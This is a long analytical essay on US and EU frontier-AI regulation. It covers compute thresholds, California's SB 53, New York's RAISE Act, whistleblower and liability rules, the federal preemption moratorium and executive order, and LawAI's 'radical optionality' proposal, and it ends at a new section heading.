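The weakness of compute is that it is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A rule based on proxies can stop serving its purpose, which a LawAI article calls the "governance misspecification problem". With compute, this could happen quickly. According to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with about 6×10^24 operations in 2027 could match one trained with 10^26 in 2024, and a threshold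 still set at 10^26 would not cover the newer model.

Improvements made after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at far lower cost. Some small, specialised models are also dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but regulators may struggle to verify what data a developer used.

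Pistillo and colleagues therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they want regulators to be able to change the threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute works even as a filter. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and that relying on thresholds means overestimating how well we can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

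*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that companies are turning to inference, the compute a model uses while answering, to improve results. Rules based on the size of the first training run would miss those gains. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo partly answer this problem by arguing that, for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. That helps a regulator rank models, but a fixed threshold is still unreliable because a model just below it could outperform one above it by using more inference compute.

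Some drafters have added a second test to compensate, and its effect depends on whether they join the two tests with "or" or "and". In May 2024, California's SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill, covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have covered future models that reached that performance with less compute. The final version covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Large models would have dropped out of coverage as computing got cheaper, and only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure.

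A more unusual option is to define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. Similarly, under American chemicals law, a substance that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list counts as new and needs the agency's permission. Models would leave the frontier category as regulators became familiar with them, which would keep the category small without anyone revising a numerical threshold. But someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar enough, and that decision is much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

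### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, and then 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. The total is 1.1×10^26, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 covers the model only if both stages count.

California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The model therefore passes the threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. The law may cover the developer much earlier, because its definition of a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to pass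 the threshold. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it is a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training. If it releases the model after pre-training and does nothing more, the law doesn't apply to that model.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The EU total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that another model produces). The developer in the example passes the threshold an eighth of the way through pre-training, so the dispute over reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result.

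New York's RAISE Act is harder to apply. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, but did not specify which stages of training count. The developer could argue that only the 8×10^25 operations of pre-training count, since published estimates of training compute usually cover just the final pre-training run. The state could reply that reinforcement learning is also training in the ordinary sense, which seems the better argument. New York revised the act before it became final in 2026, so this analysis applies only to the 2025 text.

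Suppose the developer distils the large model into a small one, using 10^24 operations to generate the large model's answers and 6×10^24 to train the small model on them. Assume 10^24 operations cost $1 million, so the large model cost $110 million and training the small one cost $6 million.

| Law | Large model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered | Probably not covered |
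| New York, June 2025 text | Covered if reinforcement learning counts | Covered if the large model is, because it cost more than $5 million |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | No presumption at 7×10^24, but the European Commission can designate it |

New York's 2025 text had a special rule for distilled models, and the EU has a regulator that can examine what a distilled model can do. California has neither, although a distilled model might be nearly as capable as the larger model it came from.

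California could close the gap by changing how it counts compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours including the compute of "teacher" models used for distillation, and warns that narrow counting lets developers hide much of their work. The small model's total would then include the large one's 1.1×10^26 operations, so the law would cover it. But the law would also cover a weak chatbot trained on a few thousand of the large model's answers, unless it set a minimum amount of distillation or added a capability test.

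Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, suggest a more practical division by type of duty. One filing can cover a whole family of similar models if a duty only produces paperwork, but a duty meant to prevent a particular misuse may have to extend to distilled models, because otherwise people could use those instead.

### The California working group

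Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. On 8 April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo sent comments on the group's draft report on their own behalf rather than the institute's.

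They agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were the best tool available for now. They mainly asked that the final report stress updating, which they called perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expected legislators to leave it out unless someone championed it, and wrote that the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. This was wrong. As Arnold's own 2024 paper with Bullock explains, the final bill told a state agency to set new compute thresholds from 2027, though the agency could not change the dollar figures.

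For legislators who fear that an agency will use updates to expand its power, they also suggested that a law could name a competent agency, schedule regular reviews and include a purpose clause limiting future updates to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field. They recommended pairing compute with capability tests, placing lighter duties on smaller companies, and generally exempting open-source models, with the option of ending the exemption if the risks grow.

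The working group published its final report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that policymakers need ways to update numerical thresholds and "to change the metrics altogether". Arnold and Bernardo wanted something close to this, but their comments can't have been the source of the idea, because they had praised the draft for already accepting the need to update. They had also asked the group to add four criteria for a good threshold, such as how hard it is to evade. The passage on thresholds that the committee quotes still relies on the draft's original three: how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the measure is to calculate, and whether outsiders can verify it.

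Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to reduce opposition. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier model" continues to mean models at the frontier. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and it can recommend measures other than compute. The law includes much of the procedure that Arnold and Bernardo described, including regular review, a named reviewer, public input and something like a purpose clause, but it does not let the department change the definitions itself.

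This could cause a long delay. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, developers would by then need only an eighth of the compute to get the same result. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend its thresholds itself, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

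SB 53 also has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Arnold and Bernardo had supported tiers like this, but legislators didn't adopt their other suggestions about scope. The definition has no capability test, and open-source developers get no exemption.

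### Whistleblowers

LawAI staff also sent the working group comments on whistleblowers and on liability and insurance. SB 53 does much more about whistleblowers than about liability and insurance.

California already protected employees who report violations of the law, but reckless plans aren't always illegal. For example, a tester might find that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and her employer might plan to release the model anyway. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, among others, but the new provision doesn't cover reports to a journalist.

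If the company fires an employee after she makes a report and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A large developer must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it must send them monthly updates on its investigation.

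The whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the law because they apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. The tester could therefore report the small distilled model even though it falls below the compute threshold. But the rules protect her only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not protect an engineer who notices the same problem while working on the company's billing software. They also do not protect outside contractors, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. That is a serious gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models, since the people most likely to find a danger would have the least protection.

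### Liability and insurance

SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million per violation to $1 million. SB 1047 had proposed penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For the $110 million model in the example, those limits would have been $11 million and $33 million.

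Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm might consider that models trained with more compute are generally more capable. They also think that a company's public safety commitments may create a legal duty to take care. On that reasoning, the frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish could be used as evidence against them.

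Liability is attractive because legislators don't have to predict which models will be dangerous or which precautions will work. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to find the best precautions itself, and it usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. Liability also avoids much of the difficulty of defining which models the law covers. Capability tests work badly as a trigger for duties that apply before training, but after an accident a court can look at what the model did. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model product liability bill for states accordingly defines frontier models by what they can do, including after fine-tuning, and excludes models built for a single narrow task.

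The main argument against relying on liability is that it works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and a purely profit-seeking company would spend no more than that. Some disasters would also leave no functioning court in which to sue.

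Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem. If the law required $100 billion of cover, insurers would expect to lose about $80 million on the model, after the company's own $20 billion. They would charge for that and might refuse to insure a company that didn't test its models properly. But $80 million is still far below $1 billion. Insurers would also have to price a kind of accident that has never happened. They might charge too little, or refuse to cover anyone, which would turn the insurance requirement into a ban.

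Proving who caused the harm is also difficult. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer will blame the criminal, and perhaps also the company that built the app he used. Arnold gave the Senate a similar warning in 2023. Legislators can make causation easier or harder for plaintiffs to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York's 2025 bill set a narrower standard than California's law, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could argue that an attack by one criminal among millions of users is never a probable consequence of its activities.

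## Federal preemption of state AI laws

The federal government can override state laws like California's SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to Reason (2025), it covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. In June the Senate Commerce Committee, which had taken up the proposal, said the moratorium would keep states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation".

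Supporters of the moratorium worried that companies would soon face fifty sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, named New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act as costly mandates that the moratorium could cover. Colorado's act, which had not yet taken effect, required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems didn't discriminate unlawfully in areas such as hiring and healthcare.

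### Getting past the Byrd Rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the moratorium almost certainly lacked them. The House therefore put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, however, each provision of a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue in a way that isn't "merely incidental" to some other purpose, or be a necessary term or condition of a provision that does. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision breaks the rule, and overturning a ruling against one takes 60 votes.

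The House attached the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems. *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (Weil, 2025), a Lawfare commentary that LawAI also published, argues that it is absurd to call a ten-year ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. Weil pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian advised against a minimum wage increase and legal status for some undocumented immigrants, both of which would have affected the budget much more directly. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also said it might not survive, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*.

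Weil was probably right about the House text, but he didn't foresee that Cruz's committee would get around the problem by rewriting the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted that version in June, a move that Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise.

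The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The government had already committed the money to states, but they had not spent any of it. The Senate text offered another $500 million, and states that wanted a share had to stop enforcing AI laws. On 25 June the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to the Center for American Progress.

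The table compares the versions. The last column follows LawAI's reading of the text.

| Version | Length | States it would bind | Broadband money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | 10 years | All | None |
| Senate, first version with $500 million | 10 years | States receiving any newly committed BEAD money | A state's whole award |
| Senate, revised | 10 years | States taking part of the $500 million | A state's whole award |
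| Blackburn amendment, 29 June | 5 years | States taking part of the $500 million | A state's whole award |

On 26 June Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock wrote a private memo about the remaining flaws and published it a few days later. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the text threatened all $42.45 billion, not just the new $500 million. Most of the condition's force would then come from existing funding, which was worth 85 times the new spending. They thought the parliamentarian might already have noticed this.

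Their other objection was that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. The text said no state bound by it "may enforce" AI laws, and it didn't limit the penalty to withdrawing money. Courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. An AI company could therefore ask a federal court to rule that a state couldn't enforce its law, or raise the moratorium as a defence when the state sued.

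Arnold and Bullock accepted that a grant could validly require a state to promise not to enforce AI laws, but argued that it could not require the state to face lawsuits by companies with no part in the grant. Cruz might have replied that a state accepts this risk along with the money, and that such suits only hold it to its promise. Arnold and Bullock suggested an easy fix, which was to make the loss of the new money the only penalty.

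### What Missouri could have lost

*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) had already explained how the broadband clause would work. Missouri's allocation was $1.7 billion, about 4% of the program. If it also received 4% of the new money, its share would be $20 million.

1. Missouri accepts the $20 million and agrees not to enforce laws that regulate AI.
2. Its attorney general later fines a company under a state law requiring chatbots to tell users they are software.
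3. The company goes to court, where a judge may stop the state from enforcing that law.
4. Commerce finds that Missouri has broken the condition, perhaps unintentionally, and uses a new power to withdraw "grant funds awarded" to such a state.
5. Nothing limits that phrase to the new money, so Missouri could lose the $20 million and the $1.7 billion.

Under the first version, refusing the new money would not have fully protected Missouri. Commerce could have withdrawn part of the state's existing award for poor performance, and Missouri could have recovered it only by accepting the moratorium. The revised text prevented this by protecting states that took none of the $500 million, according to a sequel, LawAI's *The AI moratorium*. Rich states like California could then refuse the money and keep regulating, but this would be harder for poor rural states.

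The committee answered that the pause was voluntary, binding only states that took the new money, according to a trade report reposted on longform.social. That was true of the revised text, but it didn't address LawAI's point about how much a state would risk by accepting. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, published the same reading as LawAI, though it relied partly on LawAI. Kristian Stout, who supported a moratorium, warned against tying it to broadband, according to ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025).

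Bullock and Arnold first wrote that the clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered the earlier funding. In the Byrd Rule memo, they called this reading the most likely but not certain. The more cautious view seems right, because courts expect Congress to state the conditions of a grant clearly, and a judge might have required more explicit language before letting a $20 million grant put $1.7 billion at risk.

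### The Blackburn amendment

The 29 June version was meant to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and on recording artists' rights, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from imitation. Earlier Senate drafts had exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that treat AI like any other technology. The new text listed the laws Blackburn cared about as examples of these, but exempted them only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

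In another memo, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws it listed. The text listed "common law" last, with a comma before the burden test, which suggested that the test applied to every law on the list. Ordinary negligence law would pass the test. A warehouse worker injured by an AI-controlled forklift can sue under the same rules that apply to a careless human driver, so AI carries no special burden. The ELVIS Act might not pass because, in their view, AI companies would bear almost all of its burden.

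Tennessee could have argued that the burden on AI companies was proportionate, since they make the software that clones voices. It might have won, but only after a lawsuit. Arnold and Bullock made the safer prediction that the new phrase would cause a lot of litigation. Just Security later made a similar point about a White House proposal that used "undue burden", a term with no established meaning in federal preemption law.

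On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn was instrumental in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The vote made LawAI's two Byrd Rule objections moot before anyone had ruled on them.

### The executive order

The administration then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November 2025, and President Trump signed a very similar one on 11 December. He could not preempt state laws himself, so he told officials to sue states, look for grants they could withhold, and consider federal rules that might override state law. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

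The leaked draft criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative, but the signed order mentioned neither. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) therefore lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He also noted that a much-discussed exception for child safety laws covered only the order's proposal for legislation, not its lawsuits or grant conditions.

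One ground for the lawsuits was the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Bullock took this to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses. A law that exempted only Californian developers would probably be unconstitutional, but SB 53 has no such exemption.

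Supporters of the theory prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock answered that the Court had distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws. He also thought judges were unlikely to overrule New York's legislature on whether the RAISE Act makes people safer.

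Bullock seems right about the result, but he gave *Pike* too little weight. In *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six justices who still accepted its balancing test, so a company could try to prove an excessive burden on interstate commerce. That would be difficult with SB 53, which mostly requires safety plans that the largest developers already publish. Bullock had called the commerce clause claim "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), which analyzed the leaked draft. A month later he called it "legally dubious", which is fairer. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, also said the theory required discrimination against other states, according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025).

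The order also proposed suing states whose laws conflict with existing federal regulations, but few federal AI regulations existed. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI that would override state laws. Bullock doubted that the commission, which regulates telecommunications, had this power. He quoted Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called a similar idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

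Bullock expected the grant conditions to affect states more than the lawsuits would. The order threatens more than $21 billion in BEAD money that states had planned to use for something other than building networks. Missouri planned to spend $800 million on building, which leaves $900 million at risk. Missouri could have protected itself under the Senate's revised moratorium by refusing new money, but under the order it could lose the $900 million just for having a law on Commerce's list.

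The administration argues that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a law about AI companies' safety reports has little effect on anyone laying cable. Congress also set the formula for distributing the money and did not authorise Commerce to withhold it over AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of receiving grants.

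Further research made Bullock more cautious about the states' chances. In November he had thought they could challenge Commerce under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted BEAD decisions from it. Courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, so states would need to rely on a narrow exception for agencies that exceed their powers. He still gave them "at least a decent chance", but thought years of delay might discourage them from passing laws even if they could win.

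There is already some evidence of this. During a debate in Missouri, colleagues of state senator Joe Nicola said they feared that one of his bills would endanger the $900 million, according to a trade report reposted on longform.social. In Louisiana, legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills.

The administration's broader case is about policy. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" threatened innovation and America's lead in AI. He also said the government would challenge only the most onerous state rules and would protect children's safety, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Even if these arguments are right, the president may not have the power to act without Congress. In *Examining the Landscape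 and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray also expected the government's legal theories to face significant obstacles in court.

### Bullock's alternative

Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, because such development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He objected to deciding the whole division of power between the federal government and the states at once, before anyone knows what problems AI will cause, but not to preemption in general.

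Bullock's evidence is mostly historical. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage and on airport zoning. Cities were the first main regulators of electricity, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states. He wrote that if Congress had banned state electricity rules in the early years, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians.

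He made four recommendations for Congress:

- Preempt only as much state law as the new federal policy replaces. A federal whistleblower law for AI companies could displace California's whistleblower rules but should not affect state laws on self-driving cars.
- Choose narrow, well-understood categories of state law.
- Leave an area unregulated only after deciding that neither states nor the federal government should regulate it.
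- Keep the arrangement open to revision, perhaps by limiting preemption to two years.

He thought a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, came close to the right balance. The proposal, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted*, combined preemption with federal rules. It would require developers to be more open about their models and preempt state laws in four categories, including algorithmic pricing, for three years. Bullock thought another of the categories, "mental health", was far too broad.

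Supporters of immediate, broad preemption have a good answer to the history. Congress had decades to divide up authority over airlines and electricity, but states are passing AI laws much faster. Andy Jung of TechFreedom argues that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Kevin Frazier argues on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment that a large state can in effect impose its preferences on people elsewhere, who can't vote there. If California requires a change to a model, for example, a developer may find it cheapest to make that change for everyone.

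Bullock conceded that early state rules can be hard to undo and that a polarised Congress may struggle to preempt them one category at a time. His two-year limit makes preemption harder, because Congress would have to act again every two years or let the state laws return. He answered that bad state laws build support for overriding them, as Colorado's had. Companies would still have to comply with a bad law in the meantime.

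Even so, the case for a narrow approach seems stronger. A broad moratorium would stop states from experimenting and remove much of the pressure on Congress to write federal rules. Historians of technology regulation at the Carnegie Endowment also concluded in 2025 that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now. They thought the case for federal action was strongest in AI model development.

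### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Its first major target was Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April, arguing that it compelled speech and regulated systems everywhere if they affected even one Colorado resident. The department joined the case two weeks later.

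According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department's own complaint argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It did not use the commerce clause. The act let companies use AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department considered discrimination in itself. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, a department official, accusing states like Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department's choice of argument fits Bullock's low opinion of the commerce clause theory, but the department may have left that theory to xAI, which had already raised it.

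No judge decided the question. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement with lighter disclosure rules. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges. The lawsuit may therefore have helped remove the law, though Polis had criticised the act for some time and Colorado's leaders were already considering changes in 2025.

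In July xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. A judge refused to block the ban on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company had relied on free speech rather than preemption, and the judge did not discuss who was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

Courts have neither agreed nor disagreed with LawAI about the order. At the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on the task force's theories, according to Broadband Breakfast, or on the Federal Trade Commission's claim that it can displace laws like Colorado's. Bullock had rejected an early form of that claim, that Colorado's act forced models to give deceptive answers, arguing that the act banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false answers. The Rhode Island ruling on transport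 grants supports his view of the grant conditions, but it concerned a different program without BEAD's limits on lawsuits.

Congress has moved closer to his approach. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them regulate its use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months. The limits on states and the duties on developers would expire after three years. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* reports that Bullock defended the draft against many of its critics. The article favours federal rules but disagrees with part of his analysis.

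The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It bars new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is close to Bullock's idea of matching preemption to federal policy. Trahan may go ahead with her federal floor without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, so they will still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Those votes may be hard to find for a bill that lets California keep its stricter rules.

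## Radical optionality: keeping the power to regulate later

Bullock objected to broad preemption because it would settle the division of power before anyone knew what problems AI would cause. LawAI has extended this reasoning into a general strategy called radical optionality, in which governments avoid strict rules for now but quickly build the staff, sources of information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 20 April 2026) makes the full case.

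The idea is at least a year older, since Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025) advertised a talk of that name for 30 April 2025. LawAI describes its 2025 work on the same problem as "adaptive governance". Bullock (2026) calls radical optionality a guiding philosophy for the institute, which considers it when choosing research projects, bills to comment on and policies to support.

### Delay, precaution and sunset clauses

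Under radical optionality, a company developing an AI agent that may be able to break into computer networks can carry on, but it has to report its test results, and the government hires people who can understand them. A government that simply delays does nothing until the agent hurts someone, while one that follows the strictest form of the precautionary principle bans the agent until the company proves it is safe.

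Winter and Bullock reject the strict precautionary principle because a ban can also do harm, for example if AI would have helped prevent a pandemic. They think radical optionality may be compatible with the EU's milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This makes an existing rule easier to drop, while radical optionality mainly aims to make future rules easier to write. These aims can conflict. If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse, for example, the government loses its best existing basis for making developers report training runs.

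The proposal is radical mainly because it would have governments commit "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keeping their options open.

### The argument and its weakest premise

LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the essay, lists four assumptions. Together with the rest of the essay, they give roughly this argument:

1. AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did within ten years, but nobody knows what it will be able to do or what risks it will create.
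2. Such a technology will have military uses, so governments will have to regulate it to some degree.
3. Regulating too early and regulating too late both carry large costs.
4. Building the capacity to regulate well takes years.
5. Some measures would help in most possible futures and would hardly slow innovation.

Governments should therefore take the measures in the last premise now and leave most other rules until they know more.

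The paper doesn't defend its claim about ten years, but its argument needs only a real possibility that the claim is true. Its case that government will have to step in rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which even libertarians would not let people buy freely. The comparison is persuasive for AI with serious military uses, but it does little to show how much regulation other AI needs.

Their main example of regulating too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to control home taping but soon became mostly obsolete because of personal computers. They also cite the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047. Months after legislators passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its reasoning system R1. The figure excludes earlier experiments, but it still shows how quickly a cost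 threshold can become outdated.

But early action has sometimes worked. The essay credits the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with reversing the damage. Governments agreed to the treaty in 1987, before scientists had fully explained the hole over Antarctica, and tightened it later. This example supports adopting flexible rules early rather than waiting to regulate.

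The authors expect late regulation to be hasty and harsh, because an unprepared government would be acting in a crisis. Outside groups agree that preparation takes time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, for example, cites long lead times for infrastructure such as highly secure computers.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about cheap, widely useful measures. Winter and Bullock say that the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Answering the follow-up questions would have added work, but the burden would still have been small for companies of that size.

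Their argument for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. They write that a measure with only a 5% chance of some benefit would still be worth its cost because the stakes are so high. This depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion, and a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of improving the outcome by 0.01%. The expected benefit is $500 million, half the cost. If the possible improvement is 0.1%, the expected benefit is $5 billion. Governments also have to choose between programmes, so they need to know which ones are likely to work.

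A preview version of the essay also listed the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list leaves it out, though the authors still say they expect new technologies to do more good than harm in the long run. Someone who thought the next generation of models would probably cause a catastrophe could accept all five premises above and still want a ban today. Winter and Bullock reply that such a person should still support their measures, because the measures are better than nothing and have a chance of becoming law.

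### What governments would do now

Most of the measures would give officials more information. Developers would publish some facts about their models and send more sensitive ones, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, to a federal office. Auditors would later check whether companies followed their own safety plans. The national security think tank CNAS (2025) also concluded that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government will probably not be enough.

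Whistleblower protection would let employees report facts that a company leaves out. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers even if no one has broken a law. They also suggest assuring companies that exchanging certain safety information won't violate antitrust law.

They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main team for testing AI models, a statutory basis, a broader mandate and more money. CAISI could then test models itself, and the government would subsidise independent testers. According to LawAI, the center's annual budget is about $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much.

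To protect models from theft, the government would write voluntary security standards and could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts. Companies that don't want federal money would bear little cost, but they could ignore the standards.

The essay does not propose a general standby power to halt AI development. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers because a government might abuse them. The closest thing they propose is an if-then rule, which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a rule might require a developer to disconnect its agents from the internet if one of them broke into an outside network. The developer would have no new duty before then, and officials wouldn't need to write a rule during the emergency. But an agency could adopt such a rule only if Congress had given it the authority.

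### Bringing experts into government

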